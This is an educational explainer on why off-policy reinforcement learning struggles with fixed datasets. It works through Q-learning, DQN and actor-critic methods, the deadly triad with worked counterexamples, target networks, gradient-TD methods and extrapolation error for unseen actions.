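# Why off-policy reinforcement learning struggles to learn from a fixed dataset

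## Background: learning action values from stored experience

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from rewards. The agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. Nobody tells the agent which action is right, so it has to learn from the rewards which actions lead to high reward, sometimes thousands of steps after taking them.

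Most reinforcement learning algorithms act, observe the result and revise their estimates as they go. In offline reinforcement learning (called "batch" in older papers), the agent can't try actions and must learn the best behaviour it can from a fixed dataset of experience produced by some other policy, person or machine. Off-policy algorithms often end up with worse behaviour than that recorded in the dataset, even though they seem well suited to the task because in theory they can learn from anybody's experience. Their estimates of future reward can also become absurdly large.

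### Action values and the Bellman equations

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is any rule for choosing an action in each state, with or without randomness.

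The agent aims to maximise the expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting also limits how large the return can be. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. An estimate of 5,000 must therefore be wrong for any policy, and we can tell this without running the policy.

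The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. An agent with accurate action values doesn't need a model of its environment to choose an action. It can take the greedy action, the available one with the highest value.

Values at neighbouring moments have to agree with one another, and the Bellman equation expresses how. For a policy that picks a single action π(s) in each state,

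Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′)) ]

where E averages over the rewards and next states that the environment produces after action a in state s. The best achievable values, Q*, satisfy a version with a maximum in it:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of doing as well as possible from the next state onward.

If the transition probabilities are known, the equation for Q* also gives an algorithm for computing it. The algorithm starts with any table of guesses, computes the right-hand side for every state-action pair, writes the results into the table, and repeats. Each round shrinks the largest error in the table to at most γ times its previous size. If every guess about the next state is off by at most e, then their maximum is too, and multiplying by γ leaves an error of at most γe. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement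 Learning*, a survey of the field, treats this contraction as the fundamental property of such updates. Guaranteeing a hundredfold reduction in error takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99.

### Q-learning, and what makes it off-policy

An agent rarely knows the transition probabilities. Q-learning makes do with one observed transition (s, a, r, s′) at a time:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

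Here α is a step size between 0 and 1, and the bracketed term is the one-step target. The target combines an observed reward with the table's current estimate of the value of s′. Using one estimate to train another is called bootstrapping.

Murphy gives an example with three cells in a line, S1 to S3, where moving down from S3 leads to an exit and gives a reward of 1. All other rewards are zero, γ is 0.9, α is 1, and every table entry starts at zero. In the first episode, the agent eventually leaves through the exit, so the entry for "down from S3" becomes 1. In the second, it steps down from S2 to S3, and "down from S2" becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, "down from S1" becomes 0.81, as the effect of the reward spreads back one transition at a time.

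In that third episode, after going down from S2 to S3, the agent explores by going back up. SARSA, the on-policy relative of Q-learning, builds its target from the action the agent actually takes next. It would use the value of "up from S3", which is still zero, and would overwrite the 0.9 for "down from S2" with 0 until a better episode restored it. Q-learning uses the maximum value over the actions at S3, which is 1, so the exploratory move leaves the 0.9 unchanged.

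In off-policy learning, the behaviour policy produces the data, and the table is meant to hold the values of a different policy, the target policy, which in Q-learning is the greedy one. Singh et al. define off-policy algorithms as those that may update their estimates using hypothetical actions, meaning actions other than the ones executed. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015) explains why this is legitimate: for a deterministic target policy, the expectation in the Bellman equation depends only on the environment. Once s and a are fixed, the reward and next state do not depend on which policy chose a. Murphy concludes that the transitions can come from any source, including older versions of the policy and the logs of a system that never used reinforcement learning.

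### Why it converges in a table

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later text with the same main title as Murphy's survey, gives the full convergence theorem for Q-learning in a finite problem with a separate table entry for every state-action pair. The table converges to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes for each pair add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

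Q-learning converges partly because the Bellman operator is a contraction and each update, on average, moves an entry toward the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Individual updates are noisy, since a single transition shows only one of many possible next states, and any one target may be too high or too low. The step sizes have an infinite sum, so an entry can move as far as it needs to from a bad starting value, and their squares have a finite sum, so the random errors average out. A step size of 1/n at the nth visit meets both conditions. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) gives the full proof using only one outside result, from the theory of stochastic approximation.

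The theorem requires only that the behaviour policy keep visiting every state-action pair. The policy can be poor, random or even adversarial, and it can visit some pairs a million times as often as others. But a pair that it never tries keeps its initial value in the table forever, and the maximum used to compute another pair's target can select that value.

With a frozen buffer, Q-learning can update a state-action pair "infinitely often" only by rereading the same transitions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) shows that tabular Q-learning on a fixed batch still converges, but to the optimal values of a different decision process, defined by the batch. In that process, the transition probabilities are the frequencies in the data, and any state-action pair missing from the data ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial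 value in the table. The learned values may therefore be wrong, perhaps badly so if the table started with optimistic guesses, but freezing the data does not by itself make them diverge.

### One training step of DQN

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained an agent to play video games from the screen, with four stacked images of 84 × 84 pixels as the state. No table of action values can hold an entry for each such state, and hardly any state comes up twice, so they used a neural network Q(s, a; θ), whose weights θ are shared by all states. They called it a deep Q-network (DQN). It beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three.

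In its later, standard form, a training step goes as follows.

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a; θ), or with a small probability ε a random one, and stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer. Once the buffer is full, each new transition displaces the oldest.
2. The program draws a minibatch (32 transitions in the 2013 experiments) uniformly at random from the buffer.
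3. For each transition it computes the target y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), or simply y = r if the episode ended there. The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, a delayed copy of the main one.
4. It averages the squared differences (y − Q(s, a; θ))² over the minibatch and moves θ a small step in the direction that reduces this loss, treating y as a constant.
5. At regular intervals it copies θ into θ⁻.

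Freezing the buffer deletes the acting and storing. The sampling, the targets, the loss and the copying carry on exactly as before.

Consecutive frames of a game look almost alike, and drawing transitions at random from the buffer breaks up that correlation. The buffer also allows each transition to be used in many updates. Mnih and colleagues were worried about a feedback loop as well. If the current weights favour moving left, the incoming data will come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and that data then shapes the next weights. The buffer reduces this effect by averaging over many past policies. Because older weights generated the stored transitions, only an off-policy method can use them properly.

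The 2015 version of DQN introduced the target network; the 2013 version computed its targets with the same weights it was training. Because a network shares its weights across states, a step that raises Q(s, a) will often raise the values at s′ too, and therefore the target for Q(s, a). Holding θ⁻ fixed between updates turns the problem into ordinary regression toward fixed numbers during that time, which slows the feedback but does not eliminate it.

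### Continuous actions: actor and critic

Finding the maximum in the target takes little computation when there are at most 18 joystick moves to compare. For a robot arm with seven joints, Lillicrap and colleagues point out that even three settings per joint make 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and fine control needs far more than three settings. Searching a continuous space for the best action at every step is too slow.

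Their algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), trains a second network to supply the answer. This is the actor, μ(s), which outputs an action directly. The Q-network becomes the critic. The critic learns much as in DQN, except that the actor's choice replaces the maximum:

y = r + γ Q′(s′, μ′(s′))

The primes on Q and μ mark the slow copies of the two networks. After each step, the copies move a small fraction τ of the way toward the current weights, whereas DQN copies all the weights at once. The actor learns only from the critic. The program computes how Q(s, a) changes with the action and how the action changes with the actor's weights, multiplies the two derivatives by the chain rule, and adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that increases Q. This shifts the actor toward whatever actions the critic scores highly.

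DDPG learned more than 20 simulated control tasks this way, with exploration noise added to the actor's output during data collection. Without target networks, it learned very poorly in many of them. Lillicrap and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with the actual returns from test episodes. The estimates matched the returns on simple tasks and were worse on harder ones, but the policies for the harder tasks were often still good. This suggests that online learning can tolerate a fair amount of error in its value estimates.

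SAC (soft actor-critic), a later and very widely used algorithm, trains a stochastic policy as its actor, with an objective that includes a bonus for randomness. The critic's target uses an action that the actor samples at s′. As in DQN and DDPG, the buffer supplies s, a, r and s′, while the next action a′ comes from the policy being trained.

### Three ways of getting data

On-policy learning uses data from the current policy and discards them once the policy has changed. SARSA works like this.

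Off-policy learning with a growing buffer keeps old data while continually adding new data. DQN, DDPG and SAC normally run in this setting and earned their reputation in it. How far off-policy the learning is depends on the buffer. In the 2013 Atari experiments, training lasted ten million frames and the buffer held the latest million, so no stored frame was older than a tenth of the full run. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that such algorithms are less off-policy than the label suggests, because the behaviour policy is usually the current policy plus a little noise and the data therefore stay close to what the target policy would do.

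Offline learning fixes the dataset before training starts. The data may come from one policy or many, such as a human expert or the saved replay buffer of an earlier agent. The agent cannot test the learned policy's actions in the environment until training is over.

People accept that restriction because collecting new data can be expensive, slow or dangerous. A half-trained policy wears out a robot's motors and breaks things. A hospital cannot vary drug doses at random to see which patients recover, but it has years of records of what doctors prescribed and what happened next. Companies that rank search results, set prices or approve loans have logs of past decisions and good commercial reasons not to try an untested policy on customers. Training a network to imitate the recorded decisions works well if the data is good enough, but most imitation methods, as Fujimoto and colleagues note,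 fail on mediocre demonstrations or need further interaction with the environment to make up for them. Offline reinforcement learning is attractive because it might do better than the people and programs in the log, by using the rewards to tell their good decisions from their bad ones.

In principle, Q-learning should be able to learn from stored experience. Its update has no term for the behaviour policy, so a given transition has the same effect whether a beginner or an expert produced it. Yet when Fujimoto and colleagues trained a second DDPG agent on the same transitions that a first one was collecting and learning from, the second did far worse. This result doesn't contradict Q-learning's convergence theorem, which assumes a table of values and endless sampling of every state-action pair. A neural network trained on a fixed buffer meets neither assumption, and the theorem doesn't show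 which unmet assumption causes the failure. One possible cause, known since the 1990s, is the deadly triad, the instability that can arise when bootstrapping is combined with function approximation and data from another policy.

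## How bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data together cause divergence

Combining bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data can make value estimates grow without bound, even if the approximating function can represent the true values exactly and the data are unlimited. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named this combination the deadly triad in their 2018 textbook.

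Divergence is easiest to study in temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value v(s) of each state under one fixed policy. Its target, r + γv(s′), is the one-step target of Q-learning without the maximum over actions, so any divergence here cannot be caused by the agent choosing an action whose value it has overestimated.

### Two states and one weight

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives a counterexample to some simple ways of combining dynamic programming with function approximation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) works through a version small enough to check by hand. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both states have a true value of zero. The approximator represents each state by a single number,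 its feature φ, which is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. It multiplies the feature by one weight w, which gives the estimates v(1) = w and v(2) = 2w. Both estimates are correct when w = 0.

After each transition, TD learning makes the update

w ← w + α [ r + γv(s′) − v(s) ] φ(s)

Suppose w = 1 and γ = 0.99. The estimate for state 1 is 1 and its target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so an update at state 1 raises w. But the target also depends on w, and rises 1.98 times as fast as the estimate. If w rises to 1.98, the target rises to 3.92. In general, an update at state 1 changes w by α(2γ − 1)w, which moves w away from zero whenever γ is above ½.

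Updates at state 2 move the weight back toward zero. The estimate there is 2w and the target is 2γw, so multiplying the difference by the step size α and the feature 2 gives a change of −4α(1 − γ)w. At γ = 0.99, this change is only −0.04αw, while an update at state 1 adds 0.98αw. It therefore takes between 24 and 25 updates at state 2 to cancel one at state 1.

Updating each state once changes w by the sum of the two terms, α(6γ − 5)w, so with equal updating w diverges for any γ above 5/6. With unequal updating, w diverges when the share of updates that go to state 1 exceeds 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), which is one third at γ = 0.9 and about 3.9% at γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.99, equal updating and a step size of 0.1, w grows roughly 8,000-fold in 100 pairs of updates. A smaller step size only slows the growth.

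Although only one action is available, this example is off-policy because the states are not updated as often as the policy would visit them. An agent that starts in state 1 and follows the policy leaves it after one step and then stays in state 2 forever. After 26 steps, state 1 has had less than 3.9% of the updates, and from then on the updates shrink w on balance. Suppose instead that the data came from a different policy, which had a second action available in state 2 and often used it to return to state 1. The transitions from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to itself would still be accurate, but their proportions would be wrong, and collecting ten times as much data from that policy would not correct them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes divergence from overfitting on these grounds, since more data helps against overfitting but does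 not prevent divergence here.

A small change to the example can also stop the values from diverging. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable number u, so that v(s) = w(φ(s) + u), and started from the same estimates. The values rose sharply as before, but then fell and converged to zero. Sharing weights between states makes divergence possible, but whether it happens depends on how they are shared.

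### Why on-policy sampling keeps linear TD stable

Sutton pointed out to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that their counterexample would stop working if the states came from actual trajectories of the process. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997), they developed this remark into a convergence theorem for linear approximators, which estimate v(s) as a weighted sum of fixed features.

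Let Φ be the matrix with one row of features per state, P the matrix of transition probabilities under the target policy, r the vector of expected rewards, and D the diagonal matrix of sampling frequencies d(s). On average, a TD update is then

w ← w + α(b − Aw), with A = ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ and b = ΦᵀDr

The expected update is zero at the TD fixed point w\*, where Aw\* = b. Each expected update multiplies the error e = w − w\* by I − αA, where α is the step size. If every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, e shrinks to zero for small enough α. If any has a negative real part, e grows from almost every starting point. In the two-state example, A is a single number. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) computes it as about −0.97 when 99% of the data's weight is on state 1, so the expected updates move w away from the fixed point w = 0.

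To show that A is safe, it is enough to show that xᵀAx is positive for every non-zero vector x. Writing v = Φx for the values that x would produce,

xᵀAx = E[v(s)²] − γE[v(s)v(s′)]

where s is a sampled state and s′ is the state that follows it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[v(s)v(s′)] is at most √E[v(s)²] × √E[v(s′)²]. Now suppose that d is the target policy's stationary distribution, the one set of frequencies that a further step of the policy leaves unchanged. Then s′ has the same distribution as s, the two square roots are equal, and

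xᵀAx ≥ (1 − γ)E[v(s)²]

The right-hand side is positive as long as the policy keeps visiting every state and no feature is a linear combination of the others. Intuitively, each state is updated as often as its value is used in the targets for other states, so an inflated value doesn't go uncorrected for long.

For other distributions, the step that equates the two square roots fails. With equal sampling in the two-state example, E[v(s)²] is 2.5w², but E[v(s′)²] is 4w² because both states lead to state 2. The proof still holds if γ√E[v(s′)²] stays below √E[v(s)²] for every choice of weights, which the literature calls low distribution shift. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) use this as a sufficient condition for stability in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*. It isn't a necessary condition, because with equal sampling it fails from γ ≈ 0.79 upward, while the weight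 diverges only above 0.83.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also describe the problem geometrically. Computing the targets shrinks the distance between any two value functions to at most γ times its previous value, if each state is weighted by its stationary frequency. The approximator usually can't represent the targets exactly, so learning projects them onto the nearest function it can represent, with states weighted by their frequency in the data. This projection can increase the stationary-weighted distance only if the two weightings differ. According to Rawat, an increase by more than a factor of 1/γ, which is only about 1% at γ = 0.99, can outweigh the shrinkage.

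For any sampling distribution over two or more states, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy construct a Markov chain and a feature for which TD learning diverges, so no distribution is safe for every problem. One-step TD with on-policy data is stable but can still be inaccurate. A shorter version of their paper shows that its final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best available approximation, which is a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99.

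### Baird's star

Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample has six states arranged as a star. States 1 to 5 each lead to state 6, which leads back to itself, and all rewards are again zero. The learner estimates the value of each outer state as v(i) = w₀ + 2wᵢ and the value of state 6 as v(6) = 2w₀ + w₆, so each state has its own weight and all six share w₀. It updates all six states equally often.

Suppose v(6) starts out well above the other values. At each outer state, the target γv(6) is higher than the estimate, so the update raises w₀. The update at state 6 lowers w₀ only a little, because the target is 1% below the estimate when γ = 0.99. The shared weight therefore gets five large increases for each small decrease. Every increase in w₀ also raises v(6) by twice as much, which raises the targets of the outer states again, so the weights grow without limit. An agent following the policy would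 instead spend nearly all its time in state 6, where the updates lower the values.

The star example shows that divergence can occur even when the approximator has enough capacity. Baird's approximator has seven weights for six states and can represent any values for them, as a table can, but learning still diverges because the updates to different states interfere through w₀. The two-state example leaves open whether limited capacity is to blame, since its single weight can't represent most of the targets that arise during learning. As Rawat notes, Baird also built a version with two actions per state, in which Q-learning itself diverges.

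### Taking away one ingredient at a time

Without function approximation, each state's value is stored separately, so updating one doesn't change the others. In the two-state example, v(2) shrinks toward zero whenever it is updated, and v(1) then shrinks toward zero too, even if state 1 gets 99% of the updates. If state 2 is never updated, v(1) settles at γ times the initial value of v(2), which may be wrong but is finite.

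Without bootstrapping, the learner fits its estimates to complete observed returns. These returns don't change when the weights do, so learning becomes ordinary regression, which is stable under any sampling distribution. In the two-state example, every return is zero, so an update at state 1 changes w by −αw. The sampling frequencies then affect only which states the approximator fits most closely. However, returns are noisier than one-step targets because they add up the randomness of many steps. In offline learning, the recorded returns also come from the behaviour policy, so regression on them gives that policy's values unless the learner reweights the trajectories to correct for the difference between the behaviour and target policies.

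A learner can also bootstrap less often. A target that adds up n observed rewards before using a value estimate multiplies that estimate by γⁿ. If both states are sampled equally, the two-state example then diverges when γⁿ > 5/6. At γ = 0.99, the weight still diverges very slowly with n = 18 and converges with n = 19.

When the data is on-policy, linear TD converges with probability 1, by a theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The theorem covers only a fixed policy, so it doesn't apply to the usual situation in Q-learning, where the target policy changes with the weights. Later work has shown, however, that linear Q-learning stays bounded if the behaviour policy also changes with the weights.

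The theorem also depends on linearity. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a three-state chain with zero rewards and a smooth nonlinear approximator with one parameter. As the parameter changes, the vector of three value estimates moves along a spiral in a plane. Computing the targets shrinks this vector slightly but also rotates it, and the point on the spiral nearest to the result is further from the origin than the starting point was. The estimates therefore diverge even though the sampling is on-policy. Rawat's claim that each member of the triad is necessary for divergence holds only for linear approximators. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the spiral somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could behave this way, which later researchers tested experimentally.

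### What a target network can and cannot fix

In the two-state example, the problem starts when an update to w also changes the target. A target network seems to be the obvious fix because it computes the target from an older copy of the weights, w⁻.

Suppose the learner takes this as far as it will go and fits each set of targets completely before refreshing the copy. Both states then have the target 2γw⁻. With equal sampling, the learner minimises

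(2γw⁻ − w)² + (2γw⁻ − 2w)²

and the minimum is at w = (6γ/5)w⁻. At γ = 0.99, each refresh multiplies the weight by 1.188, and after 50 refreshes it is about 5,500 times its original size. Divergence still sets in above γ = 5/6, just as it does without a target network. Fitting less completely doesn't help, because the weight then moves only part of the way from w⁻ to 1.188w⁻ and still ends each round further from zero than it began. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise report that a target network slows the divergence in this example without preventing it. Kang proves that a completely fitted target network is the same algorithm as fitted value iteration, which alternates between computing targets and regressing on them. That algorithm has the same fixed points as TD learning, and it too can move away from them when the data are off-policy.

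Two papers nevertheless prove that target networks can produce convergence with off-policy data. Their results do not contradict the example, because they hold only under certain conditions.

*Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) studies linear approximators with a target network that changes much more slowly than the main weights. The paper adds a ridge penalty of strength η, which pulls the main weights toward zero, and caps the size of the weights in two places. If the features are also small relative to the penalty, the weights converge to the solution of (A + ηI)w = b, which differs from the TD fixed point. The paper extends the approach to Q-learning with a changing behaviour policy.

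In the two-state example, a large enough penalty stops the divergence. With equal sampling, it changes the growth factor per refresh from 3γ/2.5 to 3γ/(2.5 + η), which at γ = 0.99 is below 1 for any η above 0.47. The weight then converges to zero, which is correct here only because all rewards are zero. If the rewards per step are instead −0.98 in state 1 and 0.02 in state 2, the true values are 1 and 2, and w = 1 represents them exactly. But A and b are both −0.47, so the penalised solution is −0.47/(η − 0.47). Every penalty strong enough to stop the divergence therefore gives a negative weight, and the value estimates are stable but have the wrong sign. With η = 1, for example, the weight is −0.89.

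Fellows and colleagues analyse target networks as deep reinforcement learning uses them, with a fixed step size, k gradient steps between refreshes and an approximator that can be nonlinear. They prove that the weights converge to a small region around a fixed point if k is large enough, the step size is small enough for the regression between refreshes to converge, and fitting each regression completely would be stable. The two-state example fails the last condition, because each complete fit multiplies w by 1.188. If the step size decays to zero, as in classical convergence proofs, their analysis shows no benefit from a target network.

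In a test of this result on Baird's counterexample, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, the weights diverged when the copy was refreshed every 1, 5 or 10 steps, though more slowly at 5 and 10. They converged with 500 or more steps between refreshes. A target network probably works there, and not in the two-state example, because the approximator in Baird's counterexample can represent any values. Given enough time between refreshes, it matches each set of targets exactly. Each refresh is then equivalent to one tabular Bellman update, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the two-state example, one weight can't give both states the value 2γw⁻, and the compromise is further from zero than w⁻ was.

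Fellows and colleagues also propose penalties that vanish when the main and target weights agree. These can stabilise complete fitting without moving the fixed point, but they can't prevent divergence in the two-state example. Each round starts with w = w⁻, where the penalty is zero, so its first step is an ordinary TD step away from zero. Because there is only one weight, the round's remaining steps go in the same direction if the step size is small and the regression converges. A target network therefore removes the instability caused by a moving target, but not the instability of the sequence of regressions.

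### Following a true gradient

TD learning looks like gradient descent on the squared difference between estimate and target, but it differentiates only the estimate and treats the target as a constant. It therefore doesn't descend any fixed objective, and nothing forces it to make progress. Baird's own remedy, the residual-gradient method, differentiates both parts:

w ← w + α [ r + γv(s′) − v(s) ] [ φ(s) − γφ(s′) ]

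At state 1 of the two-state example, this update changes w by −α(2γ − 1)²w. The factor 2γ − 1, which previously pushed the weight away from zero, is now squared and then negated, so the weight shrinks however often each state is sampled. The method is ordinary stochastic gradient descent and has the same convergence guarantees.

Gradient descent on the squared one-step error often minimises the wrong objective. For a given state and action, the average squared error equals the square of the average error plus γ² times the variance of v(s′). Only the first term measures how badly the estimates violate the Bellman equation. The variance term penalises the learner for giving different values to different possible next states, even if those values are correct.

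For example, suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability. From B the episode ends with a reward of 1, and from C it ends with a reward of 0. Without discounting, the true values are 1 for B, 0 for C and ½ for A. Minimising the average squared one-step error instead gives ¾ for B and ¼ for C, even with a separate table entry for each state and unlimited data. These values increase the squared error on the steps from B and C, but reduce it by more on the step from A.

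An unbiased gradient needs two independent next states sampled from the same state and action, which is called double sampling. A simulator that can return to an earlier state can provide both samples, but a fixed dataset of images or robot readings usually can't, because it almost never contains the same state twice. The bias disappears in deterministic environments, where v(s′) has no variance, but learning can still be very slow. At state 2 of the two-state example, TD shrinks the weight by 0.04αw per update, while the residual-gradient method shrinks it by only 0.0004αw. Kang still recommends minimising the Bellman error for offline problems, in a form that corrects for the variance term.

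Gradient-TD methods, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in the late 2000s, avoid double sampling by choosing another objective. They measure only the part of the Bellman error that the features can represent. Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections*, write this projected Bellman error as

(b − Aw)ᵀ C⁻¹ (b − Aw), with C = ΦᵀDΦ

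The mean squared projected Bellman error is zero exactly at the TD fixed point. Its gradient has a second factor of A, so AᵀC⁻¹A governs the iteration instead of A. If A is invertible, this product is positive definite under any sampling distribution, even when A is negative definite.

The gradient contains a product of two averages, which a single transition can't estimate without bias. The learner therefore keeps a second set of weights, h, which it trains to predict the one-step error δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s) from the features. One common version, TDC (TD with corrections), makes two updates per transition. They appear here without the factor that adjusts for the two policies' different action probabilities:

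h ← h + β [ δ − hᵀφ(s) ] φ(s)

w ← w + α [ δφ(s) − γ(hᵀφ(s))φ(s′) ]

The first term in the update of w is plain TD. The second corrects for the effect of w on the target, which plain TD leaves out. Because the learner estimates h from many transitions, it doesn't need two samples from the same state.

With linear features and suitable step sizes, these methods converge to the TD fixed point on off-policy data, but the fixed point can be a poor estimate of the true values. Zico Kolter showed in 2011, in a result cited by Zhang and colleagues, that the error at the fixed point can be arbitrarily large if the features can't represent the true values exactly and the behaviour policy is far enough from the target policy. The two-state example suggests why. Its fixed point is b/A, and A passes through zero as the sampling frequencies move from the stable range to the unstable one.

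Gradient-TD methods have remained rare in deep reinforcement learning, mostly because they are awkward to use. They double the computation and storage, and they add a second step size to which TDC is very sensitive. Ghiassian and colleagues found that TDC matched TD's performance only when this step size was so small that h stayed near zero and the algorithm was effectively TD, whereas the convergence guarantee requires a large step size. The estimates in h are also noisy, and when plain TD is stable, it usually learns faster from the same amount of data. In 2023, Fellows and colleagues gave much the same reasons for the methods' neglect.

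Ghiassian and colleagues' variant, TDRC (TD with regularized corrections), adds a ridge penalty to h and uses one step size for both sets of weights. A penalty of 1.0 worked in all their experiments. TDRC matched TD on problems where TD did well and converged on problems where TD diverged. In control tasks with neural networks, it was always at least comparable to Q-learning and sometimes much better. They acknowledge that practitioners have had good reasons to stay with the unsound methods, because the proofs of divergence rest on contrived examples and many large systems keep the behaviour policy close to the target policy, which an agent with a frozen buffer cannot do.

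## How the training target comes to depend on actions the data do not contain

In the two-state example, learning diverged because the data contained the necessary transitions, but in the wrong proportions. A fixed dataset can also lack some actions. Q-learning then trains on value estimates for those actions, even though the estimates have never been checked against observed rewards.

### One backup, step by step

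A learner performs a backup when it computes a target and moves an estimate toward it. For a transition (s, a, r, s′) from a fixed dataset, the target for Q(s, a) is r + γQ(s′, a′). The dataset supplies r and s′, but the learned policy chooses a′. The dataset may contain no example of a′, or of any similar action, in s′. The network still outputs a value for Q(s′, a′), and the training step moves Q(s, a) toward a target that includes it.

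Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and the data for s′ contain only the actions 0 and 0.2, with true values of 1.0 and 1.2. A critic that fits a straight line through these two points gives action 1 a value of 2.0, but action 1 might make the robot fall over and have a true value of −3. The actor favors actions the critic values highly, so it moves toward action 1. With γ = 0.99, the target for Q(s, a) becomes r + 1.98, while the best recorded action would give only r + 1.19.

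The states cause no such trouble during training, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), because both s and s′ come from the dataset. They become a problem later, when the finished policy runs in the environment and reaches states unlike the recorded ones. The tutorial also explains that bad values for unseen actions are a systematic problem, because the policy is trained to maximise Q. If it can produce an action whose estimated value is far too high, it will learn to do so. *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving from offline to online training, likewise says that overestimated actions raise the targets and draw the policy toward them.

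An agent still collecting data would try action 1, fall over and store a transition that lowers the estimate. A fixed dataset never gains that transition.

### Three sources of extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs that the data cover poorly or not at all. They trace it to three sources.

The first source of error is absent data. If the dataset contains nothing near the next state-action pair (s′, a′), the value estimate there depends on how the network extrapolates, and it can be arbitrarily wrong.

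The second source of error is called model bias. It arises when a state-action pair appears too rarely in the data to show how often each next state follows. If an action earns a reward of 1 half the time and the data contain only one attempt, which succeeded, the learned value is 1 instead of ½.

The third is training mismatch. The loss counts each pair as often as it occurs in the buffer, so the network may fit common pairs well but fit poorly the rare ones that the learned policy selects. This is the problem of proportions again, and giving the rare pairs more weight can reduce it. Weighting can't help with pairs that are absent from the buffer, because they contribute nothing to the loss at any weight, a limitation that *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) also points out.

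In a finite problem with a table of values, Fujimoto and colleagues can write the error exactly. Let Q_B be the value of a policy π learned from the batch B, and let ε = Q^π − Q_B be the true value minus the learned one, so that overestimation makes ε negative. Let p be the true transition probabilities and p_B the frequencies in the batch. For a policy that picks a single action in each state,

ε(s, a) = Σ [p(s′ | s, a) − p_B(s′ | s, a)] [r + γQ_B(s′, π(s′))] + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) ε(s′, π(s′))

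where both sums run over the next states s′. The first sum is the error that arises at this pair because the batch gives the wrong frequencies. The second is the error inherited from the pairs that follow. In a deterministic chain with γ = 0.99, an error of 10 that arises 20 steps ahead still contributes about 8.2.

The error is zero for every possible reward function only if the transition frequencies in the batch match the environment's true probabilities at every state-action pair the policy visits. In a deterministic environment, one transition per pair is enough. A small dataset can then be used to evaluate a policy perfectly if the policy keeps to recorded pairs, but the estimated value may be badly wrong if it leaves them even once. In a random environment, the frequencies in a finite dataset may never match the true probabilities exactly.

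### The decision problem that a table solves

Tabular Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the optimal values of a different decision process, whose transition probabilities are the frequencies recorded in the batch. Drawing transitions uniformly from the batch is equivalent to sampling next states from that process, and every recorded state-action pair comes up infinitely often, so the usual convergence theorem applies. A pair missing from the batch keeps its initial value, as if the action gave that value as a reward and ended the episode.

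A one-state example shows how much the initial values can matter. The batch contains only the action "stay", which gives a reward of 1 and returns to the same state. A second action, "leave", is missing from the batch, and its true value is 0. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10. If the Q-table starts at zero, Q-learning finds this value and the greedy policy stays. If the table starts at 20, "leave" is never updated and remains at 20, "stay" converges to 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, and the greedy policy chooses "leave".

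An initial value of zero can be too high. If "stay" gives a reward of −1 per step instead, its true value is −10 when repeated forever. The untouched zero for "leave" is then the highest value in the table, so "stay" converges to −1. Many tasks give a small negative reward at each step until the agent reaches a goal, and in these tasks a table of zeros overestimates any action the data leave out.

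If values are stored in a table, an overestimate for an unseen action stays fixed. A neural network computes that value from shared weights, so each training step on other actions can change it.

### Why the maximum favours errors that are too high

Extrapolation errors are as likely to make an unseen action's value too low as too high, unless something about the network or the task skews them. The upward bias comes from taking the maximum. If ten actions are all worth zero and each estimate is slightly off, the largest estimate will almost certainly be above zero. The learner uses that estimate and discards the ones that were too low.

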